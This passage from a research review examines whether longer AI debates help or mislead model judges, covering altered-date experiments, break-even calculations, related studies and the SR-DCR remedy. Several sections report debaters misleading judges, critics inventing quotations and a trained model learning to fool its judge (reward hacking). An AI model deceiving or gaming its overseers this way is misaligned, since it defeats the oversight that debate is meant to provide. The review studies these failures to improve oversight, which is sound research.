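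This is the best evidence in the experiment that debate can make a judge drop a correct doubt. But the other four models scored 7 to 10 points higher at offset 20 after five rounds than they did without debate. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 criticised and revised its own answer, with no debater defending the passage, its accuracy at offset 20 was only 13.33%, half its score when it answered directly. Going over the passage repeatedly may therefore be enough to make this model accept it. The models also had four worked examples to help them when they answered directly, but the debate instructions apparently included none.

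Judges do abandon correct verdicts in other kinds of debate. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, first judged an answer separately and then discussed it. In 35% to 40% of the cases where they disagreed at first, wrong arguments led a copy to change a correct verdict. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 87.81% to 87.04%, because the copies usually agreed from the start.

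*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss. Pairs of models debated whether a response from GPT-4 contained a mistake, and one model in each pair also served as the judge. Debate sharply reduced recall in the three pairs for which the paper shows it, and the judge did far worse than the stronger model working alone. Some debaters misrepresented the task's requirements or misled the judge with overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". The lower recall doesn't show whether the judge stopped seeing subtle errors or became more willing to accept responses, because either change would make it catch fewer mistakes.

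For four of the five models in the central experiment, the better explanation is that the judge stopped distrusting every passage, not that it stopped seeing subtle errors. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, both probably happened.

### When one round beats five

Whether the shift towards trust is worth having depends on how many of the passages are false. If p is the share of passages that are false, GPT-4o's 26-point gain on correct passages and 12-point loss on altered ones cancel out when

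26 × (1 − p) = 12 × p

p = 26 / (26 + 12) = 0.68

Above that share, one round is more accurate than five. If every false passage contains a subtle error, the loss is 23.3 points instead of 12, and the break-even share falls to 26 / 49.3, or 53%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gains 37.7 points on correct passages and loses 25.7 on altered ones, so its break-even share is 59%. If every error is subtle, it loses 43.3 points and the share falls to 47%.

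These figures treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. A false alarm may cost a human checker a few minutes, while a wrong drug dose that gets through could injure someone. If a miss costs as much as k false alarms, the loss on altered passages counts k times:

p = G / (G + k × L)

G is the gain on correct passages and L is the loss on altered ones. One round is better when the share of false passages is above the value in the table.

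| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | GPT-4o, all errors | GPT-4o, subtle only | Sonnet 3.7, all errors | Sonnet 3.7, subtle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 53% | 59% | 47% |
| 5 | 30% | 18% | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 13% | 8% |
| 20 | 10% | 5% | 7% | 4% |

So the short debate can be the better choice when errors are small, fairly common and harmful. But it creates a lot of work. In a set of 1,000 passages, 50 of them false, with errors of all five sizes, GPT-4o would catch about 29 of the false passages after one round and wrongly reject 285 true ones, so only about one rejection in eleven would be justified. After five rounds it would catch about 23 and wrongly reject 38. The short debate would therefore catch six more false passages but raise 247 more false alarms, or about 41 for each extra catch. If all the errors were subtle, it would raise about 21 more false alarms for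 each extra catch.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues made a similar calculation for their restaurant reviewers. A detailed description of the assistant's checks removed the few remaining misses, but it caused so many false alarms that it was worth including only if a miss was about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

By the same arithmetic, if both kinds of error count equally, GPT-4o's five-round debate would beat a direct answer only if more than half of the passages were false. But its gain on altered passages and its loss on correct ones are each only nine or ten passages out of 300, so the two methods are tied for practical purposes.

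### How much weight the numbers can bear

With 60 passages at each offset, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. Treating GPT-4o's scores at offset 20 as two separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 41 points for its 23-point fall. The judge read the same passages each time, so a paired test would probably be more precise. But that test requires the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and the published tables give only totals.

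It is harder still to show that detection drops more for subtle errors than for blatant ones. GPT-4o lost 23 points at offset 20 and 5 at offset 200. The difference of 18 points has a standard error of about 13, so it could be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of about 11, which is much stronger evidence.

GPT-4o's flat scores after one round are also less conclusive than they look. Its lowest and highest scores differ by only four passages, but with a sample this small, the true change could be 10 points or more. The drop in false alarms is the firmest result, since GPT-4o's right answers on correct passages rose from 210 to 288.

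Zhou and colleagues describe a model's score from memory as a theoretical upper bound on its score on altered passages. GPT-4o's one-round debate exceeded that bound, with 172 right answers compared with 150 from memory, so the score from memory is a useful baseline but not a true upper bound. The bound rests on the assumption that an altered passage can't help the model, but the passage keeps its other details, which may remind the model of the true date. The debate also gives the model more room to reason before it answers.

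The published descriptions don't make entirely clear how the experimenters changed the dates. Wu and colleagues write that ClashEval moves years in steps of 20, but their printed examples for Frank Thompson move 1976 by 11 and 77 years. Ten evenly spaced changes between −100 and 100 would be about 22 years apart and, with fractions dropped, would include 11 and 77. ClashEval may therefore contain no offsets of 20, 40 or 60 years. If so, Zhou and colleagues altered the dates themselves, as they presumably did for the 200-year offset.

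How the passages were altered could affect the results. The two Lukhi examples move the date 40 years back and 100 years forward, and a later date is easier to reject if it is in the future. If the mix of directions differs between offsets, some of the apparent effect of size could come from direction. An edit that changed one mention of the year but left another would also give away the answer. According to *ClashEval Supplemental Material* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), the original collection stores the true answer, the altered answer and the numerical change for every passage. The same record for the 300 altered passages in the debate test would let other researchers check both possibilities.

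"Subtle" also means only that the false year is close to the true one, and the rest of the passage may still contradict it. For example, moving a footballer's birth by 20 years could make him far too young to have played in his first World Cup. The experiment did not test passages that mislead without a false figure.

Finally, the same model plays both debaters and the judge, so the judge's memory usually supports one debater's position before the debate begins. This may explain much of the distrust after one round. A judge from a different model family, with different gaps in its knowledge, might start out less biased towards that side.

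### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026, so the result remains untested on them.

The closest test comes from Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters and judges included Claude Opus 4.6 paired with Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with Gemini 3 Flash. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Removing the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening position, did not measurably change the judge's performance. Where debate helped, it reduced misses and left false alarms roughly unchanged. Debate therefore improved the judge's sensitivity in those cases, whereas the one-round judges in the central experiment reduced misses by rejecting more passages, accurate or not.

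However, these judges could check a solution against the problem in front of them, which a judge can't do with the year of the Lukhi census. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so it never had to defend a falsehood. The result suggests that extra rounds needn't harm a judge that can verify the arguments, but it doesn't show what would happen with an altered passage.

Carro and colleagues also used newer judges, but their debates always lasted three turns per debater, and no document contradicted the judge's memory. Some of their judges held their starting beliefs more firmly after a debate, whereas those in the central experiment drifted away from theirs. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those instructed to hold a true belief about the topic rose from 91.2% to 97.1% accuracy after the debate, while those instructed to hold a false one fell from 10.9% to 3.9%. Debate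 did correct some judges running on other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drift towards the passage in the central experiment may therefore depend partly on having a document in the debate.

The restaurant experiment also gives some reason to expect a steadier criterion from stronger models. The most elaborate description raised Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate from 58% to 96%, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed by only 8 and 11 points. When the experimenters labelled each review with the restaurant it described, the two Claude models' rates hardly changed. Anthropic made both models, so it isn't clear whether their steadiness comes from greater capability or from how they were trained. A repeat of the debate experiment would need to report false alarms as well as accuracy on altered passages at every length, because a newer judge could score better on subtle errors by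 flagging more passages overall.

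## Do longer debates help or mislead judges in other studies, and why?

In the central experiment, the judges' average accuracy on subtle errors fell from 38% to 15% when debates went from one round to five. The theory behind debate predicts the opposite, because each round should bring a limited judge closer to a point it can check. Extra rounds helped in some other experiments, but made no difference or did harm in others.

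### Why more rounds should help

Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to explain the benefit of longer debates. Alice states how many prime numbers are in a range and in each half of it. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test them all. If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points out which half. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

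Suppose the range is 1 to 16 and Alice claims that it contains seven primes, when it contains six.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9–12 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9–10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Her claims form a tree, with the total at the top, the two halves below it and the 16 single numbers at the bottom. The debate follows one path down the tree, so the judge never has to look at the other branches. Twenty rounds would be enough for a range of a million numbers, but stopping after two would leave the judge with a quarter of a million to check.

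Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. If both debaters play perfectly, each extra step lets the same judge settle at least as large a class of problems, and probably a larger one. With enough steps, the judge can settle any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

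But the honest debater has to know which half is wrong, and finding out may take far more work than the debate itself. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original scheme could require the honest debater to use exponentially many computing steps, which soon becomes infeasible as problems grow. Their protocols require only a polynomial number, which grows much more slowly, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

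For extra rounds to help, the dispute also has to divide into parts. Debaters can break up a count of primes, but not the opening date of the Suez Canal. They can only bring in other facts that bear on the date, such as the landing at Ismailia, and each of these can start a new dispute. Extra rounds may widen the debate instead of narrowing it. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater should lose if it abandons its line of argument for another, which would keep the debate on one path, but debates between language models usually just run for a preset number of rounds.

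### When more rounds are not enough

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes how long a debate must be to reach the truth in a simplified model. In each round, each debater reveals one true fact. The judge draws the correct conclusion from each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the debate can always reach the truth, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

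Short debates bias judges against true claims that depend on many facts. Suppose a claim is true only if five separate facts all hold, and the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. All five do hold, and the honest debater reveals one per round while its opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge's belief in the claim starts at 3% and rises to 6%, 13%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. If the debate ended after three rounds, the judge would reject a true claim even though every statement it heard was true.

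On some questions, the judge's verdict keeps swinging until the debate ends. For example, two debaters might argue about whether an odd or even number of committee members voted yes, before a judge who believes that yes votes are rare. Each time a debater reveals a yes vote, the judge assumes it was the last one and confidently changes its verdict, so the outcome depends entirely on when the debate stops. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating it as a warning sign of such problems if swapping the speaking order makes a large difference to the result.

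A dishonest debater can also stall with a misleading argument that is quick to make but slow to refute. If the honest debater needs K turns to prove its own case, and k turns to answer each of its opponent's d misleading arguments, then

turns needed = K + d × k

With K = 2, d = 3 and k = 2, the honest debater needs eight turns, so it would lose a five-round debate but could win an eight-round one. The third-round argument in the Suez example, that the ships had used a finished stretch of an unfinished canal, takes one sentence. To refute it, the attacker would have to show that the whole canal was open by 1882, perhaps with shipping records that the judge can't check. A longer debate gives the attacker more time to do this, but also gives the defender more time to think of another excuse.

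Longer debates help much more when each argument is independent evidence and the judge can add up the weights. Suppose the honest debater has arguments with weights of 3, 2 and 2, and its opponent has arguments with weights of 3 and 1. If both use their strongest arguments first, they are tied after one round, but the honest debater leads by 1 after two rounds and by 3 after three. On the logarithmic scale that Kovařík and Carey use, a lead of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

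This assumes that the opponent can't invent evidence. If it can make up a plausible argument with a weight of 1 in every later round, while the honest debater runs out after three real arguments, the honest side's lead over five rounds is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The best length is then three rounds. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a debate can help a judge at first and mislead it later, even if no single argument is very persuasive.

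Handfield, García and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, found a similar problem in simulations where two debaters revise their beliefs and there is no judge. Each argument has the form "A, therefore B" and rules out every set of beliefs in which A is true and B is false. If an argument rules out a debater's current beliefs, the debater moves to the nearest set that remains. For example, "British ships used the canal in 1882, therefore it was open by then" rules out believing both that the ships used the canal in 1882 and that it had not yet opened.

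If debaters accept only valid arguments, a longer debate can only help, because valid arguments never rule out the truth. An invalid argument can rule it out, and later arguments can then lead the debaters further away from it. For example, debaters might accept "the passage contains no contradictions, therefore its date is right" when the passage has no contradictions but its date is wrong. A style that constantly challenged the debaters' beliefs worked best at every debate length when they accepted only valid arguments, but less argumentative styles did better in long debates when they sometimes accepted invalid ones.

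A longer debate has more speeches that could rule out the truth. If each speech had a 5% chance of doing so, the truth would survive a one-round debate of two speeches roughly 90% of the time, but a five-round debate of ten speeches only about 60% of the time. The model probably overstates the danger, because its debaters can never return to a belief they have ruled out, whereas a real judge can change its mind.

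### Experiments that varied the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo on 400 questions about stories the judge could not read. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as a judge in longer debates, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline differs from the one in the central experiment, which came mostly from judges becoming more willing to trust any passage. Here the judge chose between a right answer and a wrong one, so its accuracy could fall only if it became worse at telling them apart. Position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer has a particular label, might explain this, and it was stronger in GPT-3.5-Turbo than in the other judges. If longer transcripts made the judge rely more on the label and less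 on the arguments, its accuracy would fall towards 50%.

Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments. They considered this the minimum for a real exchange, since a debater can criticise its opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third. They also wanted to avoid a mistake that human judges had made in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where the judge decided after each round whether to continue.

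Based on the published percentages, those judges chose the wrong answer in about 24 of the 154 debates between people. In about six of the 24, they stopped too early, after a single round. In about two more, they stopped immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could respond to their new reasoning. Some correct verdicts presumably also came after one round, so these figures don't show that longer debates were more accurate overall. The scoring system also encouraged judges to be brief by deducting 0.05 points for each extra round, roughly what a judge would gain by raising their confidence in the right answer from 80% to 83%.

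Michael and colleagues found that each round helped judges far more when the debaters were human than when they were GPT-4. They measured how much each round increased the judge's confidence in the right answer, in bits, where one bit takes a judge from 50% to certainty. The average was 0.09 bits per round with human debaters and 0.00 with GPT-4, although the GPT-4 debates were longer (3.8 rounds compared with 2.7). In each round, GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text from the story as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans.

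Longer texts may need longer debates. Han and colleagues tested Debate-to-Detect with one to six rounds on news items in four length bands. One-round debates had only opening statements, two-round debates added closing statements, and three-round debates added a rebuttal. Debates of four to six rounds also included one to three rounds of free discussion.

| Length of text | Best number of rounds |
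|---|---|
| Up to 100 words | 4 |
| 100–200 words | 5 |
| 200–300 words | 5 |
| 300–400 words | 6 |

This fits Kovařík and Carey's result, because a longer story usually contains more facts that could show whether it is true. Six rounds was the maximum tested, so the longest texts might have benefited from more rounds. For short texts, rounds beyond the fourth could lower the score.

However, this evidence is weak. Each band had only 50 items, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points. Even if the best number of rounds in each band were random, there would be about a one in ten chance that it never decreased from one band to the next. The first four settings also differ in the kinds of speeches they include, so a third round may help simply by adding a rebuttal. Only the fifth and sixth rounds add more speeches of a kind already included.

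Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied an extra debate turn during training. A model solves a maths problem, then acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the answer is correct, and the first model learns from the verdicts in both roles. It may learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problems. The extra turn lets the solver reply to the critic before the judge decides.

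In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding the reply did not help because the judge's verdicts were already reliable. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding the reply kept the verdicts more reliable during training and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply.

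The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered with capital letters, bold text and accusations. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics after reading a reply. Extra debate therefore helped the weaker judge in this study, whereas in Khan and colleagues' experiment it harmed the weaker judge and made little difference to the stronger one.

Consensus debates seem to level off fairly soon. In a pilot test in *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), agreement among three agents and the accuracy of their answers had largely stopped changing by the fourth round.

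Even a short discussion can make a judge's verdicts less consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had copies of a judge model discuss which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. On easy comparisons, Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts 12.9% of the time when it judged alone and 33.4% of the time after discussion. When the discussion was cut from two rounds to one, the verdicts were still less consistent than a single judge's. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, became less consistent on easy comparisons but more consistent on hard ones. The experiment measured consistency, so it doesn't show whether discussion also made the verdicts less accurate.

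### Longer arguments

More rounds usually mean more text. In the central experiment, each speech was limited to 300 tokens, so the judge read at most 600 tokens of argument after one round and 3,000 after five. Experiments that vary the length of the speeches but not their number can show whether the amount of text matters by itself.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave each side one speech and varied the limit from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One agent explained the right answer in a neutral tone, and another defended a wrong answer as forcefully as it could. A third copy of the same model judged the debate. The five models tested were fairly small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable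 numbers that make up a model).

Agarwal and Khanna measured how often the judge was wrong, giving more weight to confident verdicts:

weighted error = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge makes ten decisions and gets three wrong, its ordinary error rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 in each wrong verdict but only 0.6 in each right one, its confidence-weighted error is 2.7 / 6.9, or 39%. This weighted error can therefore change even when the number of mistakes stays the same.

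Most models had their lowest weighted error with a word limit between 90 and 120. Above that range, the error rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. For two others, it followed a shallow U, ending higher at 300 words than in the middle of the range. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs and that long ones overwhelm the judge with rhetoric, but they didn't test either explanation.

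The experiment's design makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. Both sides had the same word limit, but one used it for explanation and the other for emotional appeals. If both agents had written in the same style, longer speeches might have had a different effect. The judge also never saw a rebuttal, so the best word limit is weak evidence about how many rounds a debate should have.

Other evidence shows more directly that model judges like long arguments. In a tournament, Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo tended to prefer the longer speeches, so they limited each speech to 150 words in their main experiments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced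 but could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

A judge's preference for longer speeches helps the false side only if that side writes more. It may do so, because a lying debater can invent extra arguments and may be more willing to pad.

### Which explanations have evidence?

Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first, could lead a judge to keep believing an early falsehood. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this and three other biases on 369 people. Each person read one debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and each spoke three times. In most of the debates, a language model had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit anchoring or a tendency to be swayed by long speeches, logical fallacies or jargon.

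The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Anchoring shifted them by 9.2 points and length by 11.1, but neither effect was statistically clear alone. The average is probably higher than for typical rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had influenced at least one of six model judges. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so the added text wasn't just padding.

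People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. By Kovařík and Carey's test, such a gap is a warning that the debate isn't leading people to the truth. But the experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two in which the right side spoke first may have been easier.

Xu and colleagues tested speaking order more carefully by using the same models and questions in both orders. When the strongest of three agents spoke after the two weaker ones, it had less influence on the group's answer, and the group was less accurate. Four rounds of debate didn't remove the effect. This is good evidence that early answers can have a lasting influence in a consensus debate, but it isn't good evidence that a separate judge would respond the same way.

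Neither experiment tested whether anchoring gets stronger as a debate gets longer. Anchoring also fits the central experiment poorly, because the debater defending the passage spoke first at every length, yet judges moved towards the passage only in the longer debates.

Another explanation is that false arguments become more persuasive over time. Khan and colleagues suggested this because extra rounds didn't make their judges more accurate, but another of their results is evidence against it. Before each speech, GPT-4-Turbo rated 16 drafts for persuasiveness, and the debater used the highest-rated one. Over successive rounds, its ratings fell for the side defending the wrong answer and rose for the side defending the right one. This is consistent with GPT-4-Turbo's steady accuracy as a judge. Khan and colleagues didn't collect such ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge that got worse, so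 the explanation remains a conjecture for weaker judges.

Redundant text is another plausible cause. GPT-4 repeated many of its quotations in the debates that Michael and colleagues studied. Han and colleagues think too much information may explain why extra rounds can hurt on short texts. But none of these studies added repetition to a debate while keeping everything else the same. Debate-to-Detect's shared summary discourages repetition, which may be why the system could still benefit from a fifth or sixth round on longer texts.

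The honest debater may also run out of useful evidence, or fail to use what it has. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. Debaters also often repeated old quotations instead of presenting new ones. Khan and colleagues think that better quotations would stop accuracy from falling in longer debates, but they didn't test this.

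In a test of how much quotations matter, judges were most accurate when debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when debaters could add their own arguments, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. Quotations helped the honest side, and free argument gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. If later rounds contain fewer new quotations and more argument, a long debate gradually turns into the argument-only version, which worked worst. This explanation is an inference from two separate results, but it has more support than the others.

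The detective stories give weaker support. Participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who discussed other things, such as motive. People who noticed the physical evidence may have been more careful readers, so telling every judge to look for it might not have the same effect.

### What separates the helpful rounds from the harmful ones

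The next table compares the experiments on judged debate by what the judge could check and what the later rounds added.

| Experiment | What the judge could check | What later rounds added | Effect of more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The passage, which might be false | More argument from the same model | Better on correct passages, worse on subtle errors |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | Argument and quotations, some repeated | Little change for a strong judge, harm for a weak one |
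| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | Mostly new quotations | Stopping early contributed to some mistakes |
| Han and colleagues | Nothing outside its own memory | Rebuttals and possibly new facts | Helpful up to four to six rounds |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | The mathematics | A reply to the critic | Helpful for a weakened judge only |

A weak judge has more to gain from a debate because it can't solve the problem alone, but it's also easier to confuse. In the maths experiment, the weakened judge could still compare a criticism with the solution in front of it. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not look up the story, so it had to decide which debater was using the quotations fairly. Extra debate seems to help a weak judge when the debaters point to something it can verify, and to harm it when it has to rely on their word.

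Strong judges gained little from extra rounds in either experiment. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals gave their judges no measurable benefit. One good criticism may be enough for a judge who can already verify an answer.

Access to evidence can't explain all the results, because Debate-to-Detect benefited from more rounds without any search tool. But its debaters could draw new facts from GPT-4o's memory, and a news story usually contains several claims to examine. In the central experiment, the debaters disputed only one date. Once one debater had quoted the passage and the other had given the year from memory, they had little to add unless the model happened to recall a related event.

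New facts are therefore the best available explanation for why later rounds sometimes help, but the experiments also differ in their judges, questions and debaters. A direct test would keep the number and length of speeches constant and compare debates in which every round adds a new, verified fact with debates in which later rounds only restate earlier points. If accuracy fell only in the debates with restatements, the likely cause would be the lack of new evidence. If it fell in both, the cause would probably be length itself.

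## Can the weakness on subtle errors be repaired?

Zhou and colleagues' proposed remedy, Self-Reflective Debate for Contextual Reliability (SR-DCR), combines a hidden passage with a confidence score. In their tests, it raised accuracy on subtle errors for all five models, by 5 to 41 percentage points compared with five rounds of ordinary judged debate. Other researchers have worked on when to stop a debate and on letting debaters search for new evidence, but they didn't test their methods on errors of different sizes.

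### A critic that cannot see the passage

As in the ordinary debates, a defender argues for the answer based on the passage and a critic argues for the answer from prior knowledge. But this critic receives only the question, and it also argues that the passage is misleading or fabricated, even when the passage is correct. Both debaters can read everything said so far, so the critic gets the disputed date as soon as the defender quotes it, but it doesn't get the parts of the passage that the defender leaves out.

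The debate lasts six rounds. After each one, the judge labels the passage reasonable or unreasonable, and the system uses the verdict from the round at which it stops changing:

V\* = V(r\*), where V(r\*) = V(r\* + 1) = … = V(R)

V(r) is the verdict after round r, and R is the last round. By this definition, the settled verdict is always the same as the last one. If the verdict is "unreasonable" for two rounds and then "reasonable" for four, it settles in round three, but asking the judge once at the end would give the same result. The rule therefore doesn't help when the judge's early verdicts are right and its later ones accept the false date.

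The second part of SR-DCR is a confidence score for the answer from prior knowledge. A language model gives each token of its answer a probability, and the score is a type of average of these:

confidence = exp[(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

Here q is the question, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and tᵢ is the i-th token. If a model writes 2006 as two tokens, "200" and "6", with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.85, its confidence is √(0.98 × 0.85), or 0.91. If the second probability were 0.60, its confidence would be 0.77.

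Confidence scores of 0.90 or more count as high. Zhou and colleagues chose this threshold because, for every model, more than 88% of the answers above it concerned highly known facts. Anthropic doesn't release token probabilities for its Claude models, so for these the experimenters generated 16 more answers with some randomness and counted confidence as high if at least 15 matched the original.

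The final answer depends on the verdict and the score.

| Judge's verdict on the passage | Confidence in prior knowledge | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Any | The answer from the passage |
| Unreasonable | 0.90 or more | The answer from prior knowledge |
| Unreasonable | Below 0.90 | None (the system abstains) |

Suppose the passage about Lukhi gives the census year as 1966 and the model's own answer is 2006. The defender quotes the passage and might add that Iran did hold a census in 1966. The critic answers 2006 but has no document to support it. If the judge finds the passage reasonable, the system answers 1966 and misses the error. Otherwise, the system answers 2006 only if its confidence is at least 0.90. Few models are likely to be that sure about a village of 35 people, so the best realistic outcome is that the system abstains. That is also the best realistic outcome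 if the passage gives 2106, although the judge should find that date much easier to reject.

The model's confidence matters only if the judge rejects the passage. If the judge accepts 1966, the system answers 1966 even if the model was 99% sure of 2006. Judges tend to accept subtle errors, so the confidence score often has no effect in the cases where it would be most useful.

### Better on subtle errors, but not always better overall

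The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first three result columns cover subtle errors, and the last two cover all 600 passages, half of which are correct.

| Model | Subtle, one round | Subtle, five rounds | Subtle, SR-DCR | All, SR-DCR | All, consensus debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.00 | 10.00 | 26.70 | 62.68 | 59.33 |
| GPT-4o | 56.67 | 33.33 | 47.46 | 74.59 | 70.83 |
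| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.33 | 15.00 | 55.56 | 72.61 | 64.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46.67 | 3.33 | 33.33 | 69.76 | 72.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.00 | 15.00 | 20.34 | 61.67 | 60.50 |

On average, SR-DCR scored 36.7% on subtle errors, about the same as a one-round debate (38.3%), but it was right on 94% of correct passages, compared with 56% for one-round judges. SR-DCR is therefore an improvement, because it handles subtle errors almost as well without the one-round judges' general distrust of passages.

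The improvement varies by model, however. It is large for the two Claude models and fairly clear for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With about 60 passages, GPT-4o's gain of 14 points over the five-round debate and Llama's gain of 5 could both be due to chance.

With Claude Sonnet 3.7, SR-DCR was less accurate overall than consensus debate and slightly less accurate than a direct answer (70.85%). The two debate methods scored almost the same on altered passages, at about 47% to 48%. The overall gap between them comes from correct passages, where SR-DCR scored 91.04% and consensus debate 98.00%. When the judge wrongly rejects a correct passage, SR-DCR either abstains or gives an answer from memory that may be wrong.

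The even split between correct and altered passages also favours SR-DCR. SR-DCR raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 12.2 points on altered passages compared with a direct answer, but lowered it by 4.7 points on correct ones. With GPT-4o, it therefore gives more right answers than answering directly only if more than about 28% of the passages are false, or 16% if all the errors are subtle. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the threshold is about 61%.

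Some passages also seem to be missing from SR-DCR's scores. GPT-4o's 47.46% on subtle errors matches 28 out of 59, but no whole number out of 60. At other offsets, the published figures fit totals as low as 54 or 55. The system may have abstained on the missing passages, but the paper doesn't give the number of abstentions or explain how they affect the score. Counting the missing passages as wrong would lower GPT-4o's score by less than a point, and Claude Haiku 3.5's from 55.56% to about 50%.

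It isn't clear which part of SR-DCR helps. Compared with ordinary judged debate, it hides the passage from the critic, asks the judge about the passage instead of the winning answer, and adds the confidence score. Zhou and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. They write that SR-DCR outperforms methods based on confidence alone, but their tables include no such method. That comparison would have been especially useful because a confidence score takes much less computation than six rounds of debate.

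### Facts the model does not know

A confidence score can help a model use the facts it has stored, but it can't supply a missing one. If the model hasn't stored the date of the Lukhi census, its answer from memory is a guess, and the critic has to defend that guess. A low score at least stops the system from giving the guess as the final answer. A high score would be worse, because the system would replace one wrong date with another.

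SR-DCR measures the model's confidence before the model sees the passage. Measuring it afterward would create a further problem, because misleading passages often make models confidently wrong, according to *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*.

A newer method, from *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains two small predictors on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One estimates whether the model's answer from memory is right, and the other whether its answer from the passage is right. If both estimates are low, the system can answer "I don't know". Unlike SR-DCR, it uses no debate and can act on a low estimate for the passage-based answer even if no judge has rejected the passage.

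On one collection of conflicting passages, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 1.7% of the time when its memory was correct and the passage-based answer was wrong. The predictors raised this to 88.1%, and raised overall accuracy from 69.4% to 80.2%. But on questions from another collection, a method that retrains the language model itself scored 61.2%, compared with 52.1% for the predictors. The predictors also need training questions with known answers and access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models. Zhu and colleagues did not sort the false passages by the size of the error.

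### Stopping when the verdicts settle

If most of the damage to the detection of subtle errors happens after the first round, a better stopping rule might help. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a form of consensus debate in which seven copies of a model judge each item, read one another's reasoning and revise their verdicts, for up to ten rounds.

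After each round, the system counts how many of the seven judges are right on each item in a collection. If four are right on one item and all seven on another, the counts are 4 and 7. The method then fits a curve to all the counts:

S ~ w × BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(7, α₂, β₂)
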